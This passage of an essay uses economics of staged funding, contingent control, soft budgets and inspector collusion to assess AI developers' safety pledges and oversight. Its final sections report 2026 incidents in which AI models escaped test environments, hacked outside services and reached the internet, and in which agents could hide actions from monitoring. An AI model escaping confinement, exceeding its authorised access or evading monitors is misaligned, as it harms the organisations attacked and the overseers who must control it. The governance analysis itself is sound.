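A deposit works best when the custodian can estimate the harm in advance. Nobody knows at the start whether a new company's product will work, so investors often use *staged release*, handing over money in portions that each depend on a condition or a new decision.

Suppose a company needs 20 to build a prototype and another 30 to bring it to market. The prototype has a 0.3 chance of working, and if it works, the product will be worth 100. An investor who pays the whole 50 at the start loses 20 on average. An investor who pays 20 at the start, and the other 30 only if the prototype works, gains 1 on average. The project is therefore worth funding only if the investor can stop when the prototype fails.

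Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, usually over several rounds of financing. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, used a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies to test whether these investors watch a company more closely when they have more reason to worry. A factory can be sold if a business fails, but half-finished research may be worth very little, and the founders may want to continue when the investors would not. Gompers found that investors checked more often, and rounds came closer together, in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research spending and higher market values relative to their assets. He describes investors as gathering information periodically and keeping the option to stop funding companies that are unlikely ever to sell shares to the public.

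In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) examined the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. They distinguished staging between rounds, where investors promise nothing beyond the current round, from staging within a round, where investors commit a sum but pay part of it later. About 15 per cent of all the investments and about 20 per cent of first rounds used staging within a round. In two cases, the investors paid only 5 per cent of the money at the start.

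A third party could check most of the conditions for releasing the rest of the money. Investors paid when a company completed clinical tests, obtained a patent, hired a new executive or reached its projected revenue. They did not make payment depend on whether the founders had worked hard or made wise decisions, which would have been difficult to prove.

Kaplan and Strömberg did not find that the industry characteristics used by Gompers predicted the time between rounds, although their smaller sample might have missed the effect. Founders who had already built a successful company got more time before they had to raise money again. The 14 firms were not a random sample and were probably better than average. Their contracts are good evidence that experienced investors thought these terms worth having, but the study did not try to measure whether staged companies performed better.

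### Control that changes hands

Besides stopping payments, an investor may want to replace the manager or sell the company while it still has some value. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992), Aghion and Bolton asked who should have the right to make such decisions when the contract can't specify them in advance. In their model, an entrepreneur with no money needs funds from a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also values private benefits, such as running the business.

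Suppose a company costs 70 to set up and is equally likely to do well or badly. The investor receives all the money it makes. Later, whoever controls the company chooses whether to keep or sell it.

| How the company is doing | Choice | Money for the investor | Private benefit to the entrepreneur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Keep | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Well | Sell | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Badly | Keep | 20 | 15 | 35 |
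| Badly | Sell | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The best plan is to keep the company if it does well and sell it if it does badly. An entrepreneur with permanent control would always prefer to keep it. The investor could pay the entrepreneur 15 to agree to sell a failing company, but would then be left with only 35 from the sale. The investor's average return would be 67.5, less than the 70 it put in, so it would not invest.

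An investor with permanent control would sell even a successful company to gain an extra 10. The entrepreneur would lose 30 but has no money to buy the investor off. If control passes to the investor only when the company does badly, each side makes the right choice when it has control. The investor then receives 75 on average, enough to cover the 70.

The right arrangement depends on how much money the investor needs to get back. If the company cost 60, the entrepreneur could keep control throughout. If it cost 78, the investor would fund it only in exchange for permanent control. A later comment on Aghion and Bolton's paper, also titled *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that their main result about contingent control needs an additional condition. But contingent control also appears in other models, such as Yerramilli (2011), where the investor either has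 control from the start or takes it when early performance is poor.

Real contracts often follow this pattern. In 18 per cent of the financings Kaplan and Strömberg studied, the investors would gain control of the board if the company performed poorly, and voting control could switch in a similar proportion. One contract gave the investors voting control if earnings fell below an agreed level. Another gave them a majority on the board if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. Investors could also lose control when the company did well. In 95 per cent of the financings, their shares would convert to ordinary ones, and they would give up most of their special powers, if the company sold shares to the public on good enough terms, typically at three times the price the investors had paid.

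Such triggers work because the accounts show whether earnings have fallen. If the founders could decide whether the company was failing, the contract would have the same problem of definition as the king's war loan.

The triggers also protect only the people who write them. If a chemical company meets every sales target while becoming more dangerous to its neighbours, its investors still release each payment on time and the founders keep control. Contracts can include safety conditions, and some in the sample depended on a drug's approval by the US regulator, but investors care about that approval because an unapproved drug can't be sold. They have little reason to include a similar condition where an unsafe product would sell just as well.

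### The soft budget constraint

Staged release depends on the funder being willing to stop paying when a project goes badly. Suppose a project has already used 40, needs 30 more and will then return 35. At the start, the funder would have refused to pay 70 for a return of 35. But now that the 40 is gone, the funder will pay the other 30, because finishing the project means a total loss of 35 and stopping means a loss of 40.

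The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a *soft budget constraint*. He observed that state firms in socialist economies did not fear bankruptcy and paid little attention to profit, because they expected the government to cover their losses. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a lender interested only in profit can have the same problem, even without favouritism or political pressure.

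In their model, the manager knows from the start whether a project is quick and good or slow and poor, but the bank doesn't find out until it has paid for the first stage. The manager of a poor project gains from finishing it and loses if the bank stops it halfway. Managers with poor projects apply because they know the bank will continue, and they would never apply if it could commit to stopping.

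Honest borrowers may be refused loans too. Suppose a good project costs 40 and returns 60, while a poor one is the project described above. The bank gains 20 on each good project and loses 35 on each poor one, so it breaks even only if about 64 per cent of applicants are good. If fewer are, the bank is better off not lending at all, and the good projects also go unfunded.

A funder that cares about more than profit finds it even harder to stop. A bank would refuse to spend another 30 to finish the project if it would return only 25, but a government that also valued the workers' jobs at 10 would count the benefit as 35 and pay. Dewatripont and Maskin make the same point about a planner maximising the total benefit to society. Harm to outsiders makes stopping easier only if the funder takes it into account. If completion returned 35 to the funder and did 10 of damage to others, a funder that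 ignored the damage would still spend the 30.

### Making it easier to stop

The funder in the example reviewed the project too late. The completed project returns 35, so finishing it is a bad investment as long as more than 35 remains to be spent. The review came after the funder had spent 40, when only 30 remained, so it made sense to continue. If the review had come after 20, another 50 would have remained and the funder would have stopped. A funder that wants a credible right to stop should therefore make the early payments small and learn the project's quality before it has paid half of the cost.

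Another remedy is for funding to lapse unless the funder renews it, as the short grants to William III did. This doesn't change the return on the remaining 30, so a determined funder will still renew. But the default matters when deciding takes effort. If the funder would give up 6 to avoid the time, argument and embarrassment of renewing, it won't renew for a gain of 5, and the project ends. If payments continue automatically, stopping them takes the effort instead. The funder may then keep paying for a project that will return only 27 for the remaining 30, because it would rather lose 3 than argue about stopping.

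Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to divide the money between lenders, so that the first bank cannot afford the second stage alone. In their model, a bank can increase the value of a slow project by monitoring it closely. A bank that pays for both stages keeps the whole benefit of monitoring. If it needs a second bank's money, it has to share the return, so it monitors less. Suppose this cuts the return from 35 to 28. Nobody will pay 30 to finish the project, and managers who foresee this do not start it. The threat to stop is believable because the second bank has difficulty seeing what the first one did, though this would normally be a weakness.

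They also cite the simpler idea that renegotiation is harder with more parties. But requiring several funders to agree is not enough by itself. If three funders each pay 10 and receive a third of the 35, they all gain and have reason to agree. The requirement helps when they judge the project differently or cannot agree on how to share the gain. Extra funders make the budget harder only if the project needs all of them. Suppose each funder has a 0.6 chance of approving a poor project, independently of the others. The chance that all three approve it is about 0.22, but if any one of them can pay for the next stage alone, the chance that the project gets the money is about 0.94.

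Historical evidence fits this theory but does not prove it. Maskin (1996) noted that the West's decentralised economies had suffered from soft budgets, but much less than Eastern Europe's centralised ones. However, the socialist governments were also committed to full employment, which would have made them reluctant to close firms even if they had divided the money among many banks.

A hard budget can also deter good long projects. Suppose a third kind of project needs the same 70 in two stages but returns 150, and looks the same as the poor one at the halfway point. Small lenders that have learned to expect poor projects will refuse to fund the second stage. Capable managers foresee this and choose the quick project that gains 20 instead of the slow one that gains 80. Dewatripont and Maskin showed that an economy can get stuck with small lenders and short projects even when most managers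 are capable. They suggested this might help explain why American and British companies seemed more concerned with short-term results than German and Japanese ones, which relied more on large banks.

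## How the restrained party regains control

A custodian willing to withhold money can still lose its leverage over the actor. The actor may find money elsewhere, take back control of the account, or pay the custodian to ignore misconduct.

### Money from another source

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration supported the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing government of Nicaragua. Congress responded mainly through its power over spending, according to *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of the congressional investigation. In 1984 the administration asked for another $21 million, but after an uproar over the mining of Nicaraguan harbours, the Speaker of the House declared the request "dead". That October Congress passed the Boland Amendment, which cut off all funds for the Contras' military operations. President Reagan signed it as part of a much larger spending bill.

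Reagan had his staff look for a way to keep the Contras together regardless. According to an account held by the American Presidency Project, the staff of the National Security Council, a White House advisory body, began secretly running the aid effort under Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North. They turned to foreign governments for money. Around the summer of 1985, according to Raul's White House memo *Declassification of Report*, North asked General Richard Secord to buy the Contras' weapons and run a small fleet of planes to drop supplies. To pay for this, North sent Secord the contributions from foreign governments and private donors that had previously gone to a Contra leader. Later the operation also received profits from secret arms sales to Iran.

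Congress could withhold public money, but the Reagan administration used money from other sources to pay for what Congress would not, as the Stuart kings had used forced loans when Parliament refused them funds. The congressional investigators considered this worse than a breach of the Boland Amendment, because it bypassed the legislature's control of spending altogether. A memo in the Reagan Library quotes their report and the testimony of the secretary of state, George Shultz, who said that the government cannot spend money that Congress has not authorised it to obtain or appropriated.

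In a chart also held at the Reagan Library, the White House counsel's office interpreted one restriction more narrowly, as applying to the spending of "funds" and not to conduct. Under that interpretation, an official could help the Contras as long as somebody else paid. Congress can close this gap by forbidding the conduct, whoever pays for it, and it later forbade the government to make another country's foreign aid conditional on help for the Contras. But with such a ban, Congress is again relying on an enforceable promise.

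Some punishment followed. *More Details of the Iran Contra Scandal* records that the independent counsel concluded senior officials had broken laws and executive orders. Another document in the Reagan Library argued that Congress needed no new powers, because it would always find out about a secret operation eventually and could then impose severe political consequences on the president. That threat may deter a president who expects to be in office when the news comes out, but it did not stop the weapons from reaching the Contras in the meantime.

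The cutoff forced the operation into secrecy and made it depend on donors, which presumably limited its size. A custodian's refusal is more effective when substitutes are scarce or easy to trace. Money is neither scarce nor easy to trace, but an AI developer that lost its compute supplier would have to find other chips that nobody monitors.

### Taking back the account

Chad is a poor, landlocked country in central Africa with oil fields in the south. In 2000 the World Bank agreed to support a project to develop them and build a pipeline through Cameroon to the coast. A group of oil companies led by ExxonMobil ran the project and, with commercial banks, supplied more than 90 per cent of the money. Critics inside and outside the Bank worried that Chad's government would waste the revenue or use it to fight its opponents.

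The Bank tried to prevent this by controlling how the money reached the government. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009) describes the arrangement. The oil companies paid Chad's export revenue into an escrow account in London, which secured one of the Bank's loans. A Chadian law of 1999 set aside 10 per cent of royalties and dividends for future generations and 5 per cent of royalties for the region that produced the oil. About 85 per cent of the rest was reserved for priority sectors agreed by Chad and the Bank. The government could therefore spend only about 13 per cent of royalties as it liked. A committee that included members of civil society reviewed the spending programmes and advised the government on them.

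Oil began to flow in late 2003, earlier than planned, and rising prices made it worth far more than expected. During 2005 the government asked the Bank to agree to change the law. The Bank refused, and Chad changed the law anyway on 29 December. The new version abolished the fund for future generations. It also added arms to the list of priority uses, as GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters* reports.

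Within about a week, the Bank stopped the government from withdrawing money from the London account and suspended payments on all its projects in Chad, worth about $124 million according to Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006). In July 2006 the two sides reached a new agreement, and the Bank released the account. Chad promised to spend 70 per cent of its whole budget, not just its oil revenue, on the priority sectors. Chadian campaigners objected that the deal did not undo the damage to the law, and called the Bank's trust in President Idriss Déby "inexplicable".

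Chad then missed the 70 per cent target by a wide margin. In August 2008 the Bank persuaded it to repay its loans early, and Chad paid the remaining $65.7 million in September, which ended the Bank's role in its oil revenue. Chad expected about $1.4 billion in oil revenue that year, according to Sudan Tribune's *World Bank cancels funding of Chadian oil pipeline* (2008), so the debt equalled about seventeen days of that revenue.

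Chad's parliament could not pass a law to empty an account in London, and the freeze brought the government back to negotiations. But a Chadian law set the rules for spending the money, and the same parliament could rewrite that law in a day. An American nuclear operator cannot rewrite the rules for its decommissioning fund, because the regulator writes them.

The Bank also had the most to offer Chad before the oil companies built the pipeline. After that, Chad no longer needed the Bank's money to earn revenue, and every rise in the oil price made the Bank's loans less important to it. A custodian whose power comes from a loan loses that power when the restrained party can afford to repay. The account would have needed a legal basis that didn't depend on the loans in order to last.

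The evaluators blamed the failure mainly on the government's lack of commitment and concluded that no design would have met the programme's aims without that commitment. They work for the World Bank, which had an interest in that conclusion, but they also criticised the design as too rigid and rated the overall outcome unsatisfactory. They found that the Bank's involvement led to more spending on the priority sectors than there would otherwise have been. The restraint therefore did some good for a few years, although poverty and governance did not improve as intended and civil conflict returned.

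### What it costs to keep an inspector honest

In both of these cases the custodian objected to what the actor was doing. In *collusion*, the custodian or inspector agrees to spare the actor in return for some benefit. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), a working paper for an article published in 1986, analyses collusion in a model with three parties. In one example, a worker makes parts, an engineer inspects a sample of them, and the firm sees only the engineer's report. If the firm could observe every payment between the worker and the engineer, it could pay the engineer a fixed wage and he would have no reason to lie. But if the worker can reward him secretly for lying, a fixed wage doesn't discourage him from accepting.

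The firm can offer the engineer a reward for reporting faults. To keep him honest, the reward must be worth at least as much to him as the best bribe the worker would pay. Suppose hiding a fault is worth 10 to the worker, but half of any bribe is lost in transfer, perhaps because the two have to disguise it. A bribe of 10 is then worth 5 to the engineer, so the reward must be at least 5. If the reward were only 4, the worker could offer a bribe of 9, which would be worth 4.5 to the engineer, and he would gain by accepting.

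Larger penalties make collusion harder to prevent. If the worker stands to lose 100 when the engineer reports a fault, the engineer's reward for reporting it has to rise to 50. Raising the fine, a common remedy for weak enforcement, also raises what the actor will pay for silence. If the bribe loses no value in transfer, the reward must equal the whole penalty. The worker and the engineer together then lose nothing from bad work, so the firm might as well not employ the engineer. Tirole concluded that organisations exposed to collusion will limit rewards and penalties, and tend to rely on impersonal rules instead of their supervisors' judgment.

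A secret reward can be a favour instead of money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organisations usually sided with their employees and that it was very hard to get information from them about their workshops. Tirole suggests that one reason governments move civil servants around and firms hire outside consultants is that long relationships make such favours easier to return. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a company may prefer offering a regulator a well-paid job later to paying a bribe. A regulator who accepts a bribe has to trust the company to pay it, but everyone can see whether the company hired the last lenient regulator.

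### Using more than one inspector

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that dividing the work between several regulators can protect against capture even if all of them are corruptible, because each regulator then knows less about what his silence is worth.

For example, suppose one inspector checks a plant's boiler and another checks its wiring. Hiding a faulty boiler is worth 10 to the owner if the wiring passes, but only 4 if it fails, because the plant must then close for repairs anyway. The boiler inspector doesn't know the result of the wiring inspection. If he asks for too large a bribe, the owner may refuse and expose him, so he asks for 4, which the owner will pay in either case. Half of any bribe is lost in transfer, so a reward of 2 is enough to keep him honest. If he had inspected the wiring too, he would know when he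 could ask for 10, and the reward would have to be 5.

This depends on the inspector being cautious. Laffont and Martimort state their result for regulators who make only offers that the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. If the boiler inspector could safely ask for 10, and still collect his reward for an honest report when the owner refused, he would again need a reward of 5. The two inspectors must also be unable to share what they know.

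Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, found another advantage in having one body inspect a firm before an accident and another investigate afterwards. They assume that hiding a bribe uses up a larger share of it as the bribe grows. For example, a bribe of 10 might lose 5, while two bribes of 5 lose only 1.25 each. A single agency doing both jobs can split the bribe and receive 7.5 instead of 5, so it costs more to keep honest. With separate bodies, the first inspector also risks the second uncovering the deal.

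Canada's Department of Transport once set aviation safety standards, licensed airlines, ran airports and air traffic control, and investigated crashes. As concern grew about the department's independence, the government created a separate board to investigate accidents. A department that investigates its own system may go easy on it without being bribed, so the reform made sense even apart from the risk of bribery.

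Having more officials can also lead to more bribes. In an earlier model by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, each official who controls a firm demands his own payment, and the total becomes excessive. Hiriart and colleagues accept that this may happen where institutions are weak, but point out that the model takes the amount at stake as given and ignores what governments can do to reduce that amount.

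### Checks that lower the price of a politician

Checks can also make collusion cheaper. Acemoglu and colleagues argued that checks limit the rents a president can take, so the rich can win the president over with a smaller bribe. Poor voters may therefore prefer a president who faces no checks if the rich are likely to organise a bribe.

Suppose a president can transfer 30 from the rich to the poor. Under checks and balances he keeps none of it, and the poor receive all 30 unless the rich bribe him to transfer nothing. Without checks, he keeps 10 and the poor receive 20, but he is too expensive to bribe. If the rich have a one-in-five chance of organising a bribe, the poor receive 24 on average with checks and should keep them. If the chance is one in two, they receive 15 on average with checks and are better off without them. The poor do equally well either way if the chance is one in three.

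In a more unequal country, there might be 60 to transfer. If the president still keeps 10, the poor prefer having no checks once the chance of a bribe exceeds one in six. In the model, voters are therefore more likely to keep checks where inequality is low and the rich are badly organised. Acemoglu and colleagues reached the same conclusion in versions with several veto players, and in one where the president sets taxes and the legislature decides how to spend the revenue.

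The argument is about countries with weak institutions, where the rich can often buy policy outside elections. It does not imply that an unchecked president is safe, since in the example only his own concern for the poor stops him from keeping 25 instead of 10. A legal salary should also make a politician more expensive to bribe, for the same reason that rents do, and it costs voters less if it replaces theft. The same argument applies to inspectors, who may be cheap to bribe if they have low pay and little to lose, however strict the rules are.

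### Who the inspector reports to

Inspectors can lose their independence without accepting anything from the party they inspect, if their superiors can dismiss them or suppress their findings. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing centre. It belongs to the Commerce Department and evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities.

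In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

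The Associated Press then reported in November, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former government officials. The centre had no permanent director. One had lost the job within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

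Critics told AP that the centre might alter or soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. None of these reports describes the White House changing a finding. The centre was never as independent as a court, because the president can already dismiss the commerce secretary, who oversees it. However, the president has made American dominance in AI a priority, so officials close to him may be reluctant to hear that a leading American model is unsafe. An informal reporting line also makes it harder for outsiders to find out who influenced a decision.

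The halt to publication is a more definite loss. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) considers a regulator that may side with the industry it oversees, and treats public hearings as a chance for advocacy groups to challenge its proposals. Outside researchers could similarly challenge the centre's assessments by comparing them with their own tests, but only if the assessments are published. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

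## What AI developers have promised, and what became of it

AI developers have made public promises about safety while keeping the money and compute they would need to break them. A company that breaks such a promise may lose staff, customers or public trust, but usually no court or creditor can make it pay.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

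Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in Fortune that the team had never received close to 20 per cent. His half-dozen anonymous sources said it got a much smaller share of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and the sources said Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and the company did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Leike wrote publicly as he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

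Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share, so that share depended on his standing with the managers who controlled the compute.

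OpenAI also never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. One source said it could have meant 20 per cent every year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or almost nothing until the last year. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units a year, and its capacity then doubled every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. Giving the team 20 units a year would use 80 units, or about 5 per cent of the total. Giving it 5 units a year would use 20, or about 1.3 per cent. OpenAI could also have given it 1 unit a year for three years and 17 in the fourth. The team would then have waited until the summer of 2026 for most of its compute, and OpenAI could still have claimed that it kept its promise.

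In a 2024 letter answering questions from US senators, OpenAI said it was still upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described its work on the safety of current models as additional. Under the letter's wording, OpenAI could count much more of its existing work. This resembles Cox's definitional hazard, since the party that owes the compute decides what counts toward it. The four years run until July 2027, so on a literal reading the company could still meet the pledge.

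In 2026, the newsletter Tech Brew gave a lower and more precise figure for the team's share, about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. It was summarising a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which drew on internal documents as well as interviews. The figure fits what Kahn's sources told him, but the summary doesn't identify the evidence for it or make clear what total it is a share of. It is better to treat it as a rough estimate than as a measurement.

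The people who could see whether OpenAI was keeping the promise had reasons to stay quiet. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. The existence of such a clause lowers the chance that anyone will detect a breach, and that chance is one of the terms in the promise-keeping condition.

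OpenAI also kept control of the compute, so its managers only had to turn down a request to withhold it, whereas a nuclear operator would have to break the rules visibly to divert its decommissioning fund.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic would therefore have to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

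Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge. The company now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to adopting alone.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that the old thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". It had hoped governments would help by this stage, but they had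 moved slowly.

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as quoted by Futurism.

Whether it is safer for a careful company to continue than to pause depends on how much it influences the others. Suppose its own models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and a careless rival's add 5. If the careful company's research and example cut the rival's risk by 3 points, the total is 4 while both are working, and pausing would raise it to 5 by ending that influence. If they cut the rival's risk by only 1 point, the total is 6, and pausing would lower it to 5. The careful company makes this estimate itself,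 and it earns more money if it concludes that it should continue.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Deploying without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal under the old pledge, but Anthropic will now draw less attention if it acknowledges the danger in a risk report and justifies going ahead. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argued that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

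They nevertheless became more positive about the rewrite the longer they studied it. The old pledge had always had an escape clause, first for an "extreme emergency" and later for cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also accepted that the pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

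Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. By its own account, the policy pushed it to build filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025. It is plausible that a promise would work while keeping it required only modest sacrifice. Anthropic withdrew the part of the policy that could have required it to stop, and did so before it had to make that choice about any model.

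The new policy still requires a delay in some circumstances. If Anthropic has a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It must also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Anthropic decides whether either situation has arisen, which again creates a definitional hazard.

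Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with some say over the company. Anthropic could therefore withdraw its pledge through its own procedures, as Chad's parliament rewrote the law on its oil revenue. Chad's account in London was frozen afterwards, but no outside party held any of Anthropic's assets.

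Later revisions added some oversight. According to its page of updates, Anthropic (2026) gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers in April. Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, still has a section of commitments that depend on competitors.

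### Pauses that nobody ordered

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI slowed down on its own a few months later.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI was preparing to release another model, Astra, which was not involved in the attack. Early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each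 step.

OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model on 7 August. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI cited the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards during training (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). For two weeks, it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback. Its largest planned runs stayed on hold, while smaller ones continued.

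Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* put the compute used for the expanded monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models. Engineers can measure this share, which is of a different total from the one in the 2023 pledge.

The largest run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, the first it had placed at that level, and required stronger safeguards. Two days later, the company began giving selected customers access, AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

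OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws they had used, and it resumed training on 1 October.

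METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two organisations found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

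In late September OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Six months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the disclosure.

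These decisions are good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up progress without a regulator or supplier forcing it to. The delay to Astra and the shelving of its successor are the strongest cases, because OpenAI acted on test results before customers had the models. The training pauses are weaker evidence because they came after models had escaped their restrictions. In July the models had also attacked another company, which could complain publicly whether or not OpenAI acted.

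The training pauses were short, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume. A developer may lose little of its lead by pausing for two weeks or 11 days, so we can't infer from these cases whether it would stop for a year while its competitors carried on. The companies also had commercial reasons for caution, because customers are unlikely to want an agent that breaks into other people's systems. The companies would have less reason to pause over a danger that mostly affected people who never bought the product.

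### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an accord on advanced AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

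An auditor makes it more likely that someone will notice a breach, but detection does not deter breaches without a penalty. An audit can still hurt a company's reputation if the public learns the result, so it matters whether the auditors can publish what they find.

Developers were already discussing other forms of outside scrutiny, including evaluators embedded in their own teams. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wanted rules that require companies to fix the problems testers find. Rubio-Licht added that a company that fails should have to make its model safe or not release it.

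Anthropic noted in February that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The company meets those requirements partly through a separate compliance document, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

The table classifies the main promises by the conditions an enforceable promise needs.

| Promise | Could outsiders verify it? | Penalty for a breach | Who held the resources |
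|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 per cent of compute | No. OpenAI never defined the share and kept the records | Bad publicity | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's old pledge to pause | Partly. They could see a release, but Anthropic judged whether a model had crossed a threshold | Bad publicity | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's pledge to delay if it has a clear lead | Hardly. It depends on Anthropic's view of its rivals | Bad publicity | Anthropic |
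| OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models | Partly. Outside reviewers saw some systems but had not verified the fixes | Bad publicity | OpenAI |
| White House accord | Partly, through an external auditor | None in law | The companies |

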